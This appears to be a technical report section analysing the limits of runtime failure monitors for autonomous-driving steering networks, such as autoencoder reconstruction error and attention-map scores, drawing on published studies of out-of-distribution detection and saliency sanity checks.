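EvoEye's recall for whole runs needs the same caution as the autoencoder's. Its first version raised at least one alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a collision, and the first alarm came a median of 4.2 seconds before the collision. But its precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs. Many of the first alarms in the collision runs were false by the study's frame labels, because the median one came before the three-second period in which an alarm counted as correct.

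Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, also trained a predictor on recorded failures, in this case disengagements, where the system could not continue safely and a person had to take over. Classifiers reached an average accuracy of 78.8% using the car's state, such as its speed and steering angle, 79.6% using planned paths, and 85.1% using images. Combining all three gave 89.1%. The combined predictor still caught over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%.

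The car's state includes no images of the road, so the first of these results suggests that the car's motion can reveal problems that an image-based monitor might miss. But Kuhn's predictor, like EvoEye, needs recorded failures, and a new kind of failure may not resemble them.

### Unfamiliar images that an autoencoder reconstructs well

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also stay low when the image is unfamiliar. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, showed this with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder only on zeros, with a code of 16 numbers. Some other digits had lower reconstruction error than about half of the new zeros, so no threshold could catch those digits without also flagging about half of the zeros.

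Their explanation is that the decoder learns to produce a wider range of images than those in the training set. An unfamiliar image may fall within this range but far from the training images, so its code is unusual even though its reconstruction is accurate.

Denouden and colleagues therefore added a measure of how unusual the code is. For a code z, the Mahalanobis distance is:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

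Here μ is the average code of the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those codes, which describes how much the numbers in a code vary and how they vary together. If a code is a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 has a distance of 4. To calculate the new score, the distance and the reconstruction error are each divided by their standard deviation on familiar images, so that neither dominates, and then added.

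The table shows the AUC-ROC for several choices of the familiar digit.

| Familiar digit | Code size | Error alone | Error plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

When Denouden and colleagues used the code size that worked best with reconstruction error alone, adding the distance improved detection for eight of the ten digits. It helped most when the code was large enough to reconstruct many unfamiliar images. For the digit 5, it made detection worse.

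A single average may also describe road images poorly. Suppose the code is one number, with left bends near −1 and right bends near +1. The average is then about 0, so an odd mixture of the two bends would be closer to the average than either real bend. Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one digit and left the case of several familiar classes to future work.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that perfect reconstruction can occur arbitrarily far from the training data. Their proof starts with principal component analysis, which the simplest autoencoders resemble. If x is a list of pixel values with their average subtracted, the code is xV and the reconstruction is xVVᵀ. The columns of V are the learned patterns, which are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV = I, the identity matrix.

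Choose any code c and construct the image a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is:

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero whatever c is. Making c larger moves the image further from the training data without raising the error.

For example, an autoencoder that has learned to make the whole image slightly brighter or darker could also reproduce a change in brightness far larger than any in training. Pixels can't go beyond black or white, which limits how far a camera image can be from the training images, but the image can still be dark or bright enough to disturb the steering.

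The proof covers only linear autoencoders, but Bouman and Heskes explain that many non-linear networks can behave similarly outside their training range. ReLU units, which are common, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough from the training data, the set of units that output zero may stop changing, which would make the network linear there. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off, reduce this problem, but networks that use them can still reconstruct mixtures of two familiar groups.

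They found such images in practice with an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. It turned each image into a code of two numbers, as SelfOracle's VAE did in the ThirdEye tests. They searched through possible codes and produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the lowest error on any training image.

This image came from a deliberate search, so it doesn't show how often a camera would record something similar. The effect also depended on the random starting weights, and it sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. A designer could therefore test an autoencoder, find no problem, and still have an unreliable monitor after retraining it.

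Fog could produce low errors on a road in a simpler way. Suppose the usual error of 0.038 comes from fine texture that the autoencoder blurs. If fog halves the contrast of that texture, each pixel's error also halves, and the squared error falls to a quarter, or about 0.0095. If the autoencoder could also reproduce the grey haze, the monitor would raise no alarm. Something like this may explain why the convolutional autoencoder in the SelfOracle tests had its highest errors in sunshine and predicted only 4% of failures.

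Contaminated training data are another cause. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) describes an autoencoder trained on images of digits, 95% zeros and 5% twos. It gradually learned to reconstruct the twos too, and after 10,000 passes through the data the errors for both digits were very similar. A few foggy stretches in a supposedly nominal driving set could have the same effect, especially if training is long.

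### Making unfamiliar images harder to reconstruct

Bouman and Heskes review several changes to the autoencoder. One adds a memory of normal codes, from which the decoder has to build its output. This limits how well the autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies, but it also makes normal reconstructions much worse. In a driving monitor, that would raise the error in ordinary conditions.

Another method adds noise to normal images and trains the autoencoder to return the clean originals. If the network learns to remove unfamiliar details, those details should produce a large error. Bouman and Heskes note that such methods have done well on benchmarks, but that the studies don't measure how much of the gain comes from making the autoencoder reconstruct anomalies less accurately.

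A normalised autoencoder assigns high probability to images with low reconstruction error. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making normal images more probable requires making others less probable, which means raising their errors. Training therefore pushes the model to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, which ordinary autoencoder training does not do.

Designers can also include a few known anomalies in training. *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023) describes a way to train an autoencoder so that its errors on normal and anomalous images differ more. In the paper's experiments, this method detected anomalies better than a standard autoencoder. For a car, a few recordings of heavy rain might be easier to get than recordings of crashes, but the monitor would no longer learn from normal driving alone.

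Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for unwanted reconstructions before relying on an autoencoder. With a two-number code, a designer can check a grid of possible codes. For larger codes, they suggest using an optimisation method to find anomalous images with low error. This check doesn't require examples of failures, but someone still has to judge whether a low-error image is a harmless new road view or a hazard.

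### Small hazards in a large image

A small object can have little effect on the score even if the VAE reconstructs it badly. An object that fills 1% of the frame with a squared error of 0.25 adds 0.0025 to the average. Adding this to the VAE's mean nominal error of 0.038 gives 0.0405, well below the threshold of 0.056 for a 5% target false alarm rate.

DAVE-2's input has 13,200 pixels, so 1% of the image is an area about 11 pixels wide and 12 high. The next table shows how the score changes with the object's size. The last column uses the largest possible error, which occurs when the autoencoder reconstructs white pixels as black or black pixels as white.

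| Share of the frame | Score with a squared error of 0.25 | Score with the maximum squared error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0405 | 0.048 |
| 5% | 0.0505 | 0.088 |
| 8% | 0.058 | 0.118 |

An object that fills 1% of an otherwise average frame cannot raise an alarm, whatever its colour. An object with a squared error of 0.25 has to fill about 7% of the frame to raise one.

The delay can be serious. Suppose a pedestrian fills 1% of the frame at 20 metres. Halving the distance doubles the pedestrian's height and width in the image, which quadruples the area. The pedestrian would therefore fill 7% of the frame at about 7.5 metres, a distance that a car at 30 mph covers in just over half a second. Averaging over several frames would delay the alarm further.

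A designer could divide the image into small patches and use the largest patch error instead of the average error. The pedestrian's patch would then score 0.25. But the largest of many patch errors is more likely to be high by chance, just as the maximum over many frames is. A tree with complicated branches might regularly produce the largest patch error, so each part of the image might need its own threshold.

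Semantic novelty detection, proposed in 2021, compares another network's output for the original image with its output for the reconstruction. A digit classifier, for example, may classify the original as a 3 but the reconstruction as an 8. The two images may differ by only a few pixels, but the change of digit shows that the autoencoder has lost something important. The method also uses a redesigned autoencoder with a narrow code, whose size depends on the number of known classes. In tests on handwritten digits, it greatly reduced misses but raised more false alarms.

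The equivalent for a steering network would be to compare the steering angles it predicts from the camera image and from the reconstruction. If the autoencoder removed a narrow lane marking, the angle might change a lot even though the pixel error was small. The comparison would not help with a pedestrian the steering network does not respond to, because removing the pedestrian would leave the angle unchanged. DAVE-2 was trained to follow lanes on tracks without traffic, so nothing in its training would have taught it to react to pedestrians.

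SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Borg and colleagues described in 2022, combines an object-detection network with a VAE that checks for out-of-distribution input, according to Stocco and colleagues. Such a pairing could avoid the averaging problem if the autoencoder examined only the region where the detector had found an object, because a distant pedestrian would then fill most of the autoencoder's input. But if the detector missed the pedestrian, the autoencoder would have no region to check.

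The Udacity tests provide little evidence about small hazards, since they measured lane keeping and used weather that changed the whole image. SelfOracle's 77% recall therefore doesn't measure how well the system would warn of a child or a fallen box on the road.

### Attention maps that look normal

An attention map shows how sensitive the steering is to each pixel, but not whether the steering is right. A network may respond to the correct lane markings and still turn the car too little.

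Some faults can leave no trace in the gradient. Let f(x) be the correct steering angle for image x, and let h be the gradient of f. The table shows three invented faults.

| Faulty steering output | Its gradient | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) + 2° | h | None |
| −f(x) | −h | None if the map uses absolute values |
| f(x) / 2 | h / 2 | None if the software also rescales each map |

A constant offset in the steering output doesn't change the attention map, because the derivative of a constant is zero. A miscalibrated steering sensor could introduce such an offset into the training labels. The car would then pull to one side while ThirdEye's three scores stayed normal. The map might change once the car was out of position, but the warning could come late.

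MarMot, the monitor that compares steering before and after changing the image, could detect this fault. If the correct angle were 5° to the right, the faulty network would give 7° right for the original and 3° left for the mirror image. The angles should be equal and opposite, so MarMot would measure a 4° difference in their sizes. It would not detect reversed or halved steering, because the two angles would still be equal and opposite.

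Reducing the map to one number can hide other errors. If ten bright pixels move from a lane marking to a shadow, the heatmap average (HA) stays the same. The change between maps (HD) may rise when the attention moves, but it falls again if the attention stays on the shadow. The error in reconstructing the map (HRL) might still reveal the unusual location. Stocco and colleagues list scores based on image content as future work, which could distinguish a shadow from a lane marking.

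ThirdEye predicted nearly all the failures of the mutants in its tests, so their faults evidently affected their attention maps. Those results don't cover faults that change the steering but leave its gradient intact.

### Whether a map depends on the network

Some methods for drawing attention maps produce convincing pictures that hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem.

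The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A useful map should change substantially, because the network has lost what it learned. The second test trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels. This network can memorise the training images but can't learn the real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

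Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at certain steps, did not. Its maps stayed almost the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A monitor based on such maps could miss a badly trained steering network because the maps would still outline the road.

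Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps, the kind ThirdEye uses, changed substantially in the shuffled-label test. Plain gradients did well in the random-weight test, which is also encouraging because SmoothGrad averages plain gradients.

The tests used image classifiers, but part of the reasoning also applies to DAVE-2, which outputs a steering angle. The gradient of a simple function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights whether f is a class score or an angle. But random weights and completely shuffled labels are much larger faults than a poor dropout rate or a few wrong labels, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a map will change noticeably when the fault is small.

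ThirdEye's apparent use of absolute values could also make its maps less sensitive. Adebayo and colleagues studied two related methods that multiply gradients by the input. They found that randomising the weights quickly scrambled the signs of the maps, but the unsigned maps still showed the outline of the original object. SmoothGrad does not multiply by the input, so its unsigned maps may not have this problem. Randomising DAVE-2's layers one at a time and measuring how much HA, HD and HRL change would test this directly.

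*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the random-weight test can establish, showing that the result depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the correct label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and passed the test, since their maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

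This reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation but isn't evidence against gradients. Another point in the reply is that the correct map is generally unknown. ThirdEye partly avoids that problem by comparing each map with maps from nominal driving. But this comparison shows only whether a map is unusual, so the steering angle can still be wrong when the map looks familiar.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the two tests to networks that locate objects in images. Object detection is closer to driving than digit recognition is, but a detector outputs locations and classes instead of a steering angle. Engineers would have to repeat the tests on a steering network before relying on the results for ThirdEye.

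Attackers may also be able to manipulate attention maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by two other groups, led by Ghorbani and Kindermans, that changed maps in unintended ways. If an attacker could make a dangerous image produce a normal map, ThirdEye would not raise an alarm. SmoothGrad's averaging might reduce the effect of a small change to the image, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could allow for it. The ThirdEye experiments included bad weather and faulty networks but no deliberate attacks.

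### From the simulator to a physical car

The SelfOracle and ThirdEye results come from simulated drives. MarMot's results on a small physical car are useful evidence for monitoring a car through its steering outputs, but MarMot uses neither reconstruction error nor attention maps.

Real roads could make small hazards even harder for SelfOracle to detect. Such roads vary more than three simulated tracks, so the nominal errors would probably vary more too. Suppose the mean stayed at 0.038 but the standard deviation doubled from 0.010 to 0.020. A Gamma curve would then put the 5% threshold at about 0.076 instead of 0.056. An object with a squared error of 0.25 would have to fill about 15% of an average frame, instead of 7%, to raise an alarm.

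Camera noise could affect ThirdEye in a similar way. If noise made the attention map flicker during normal driving, it would raise the nominal HD scores and therefore the threshold. ThirdEye might then miss a change in attention that it would have flagged in the simulator. To measure this effect, engineers could record nominal laps with a physical car, set both monitors' thresholds from them, and test the monitors on failures staged at low speed.
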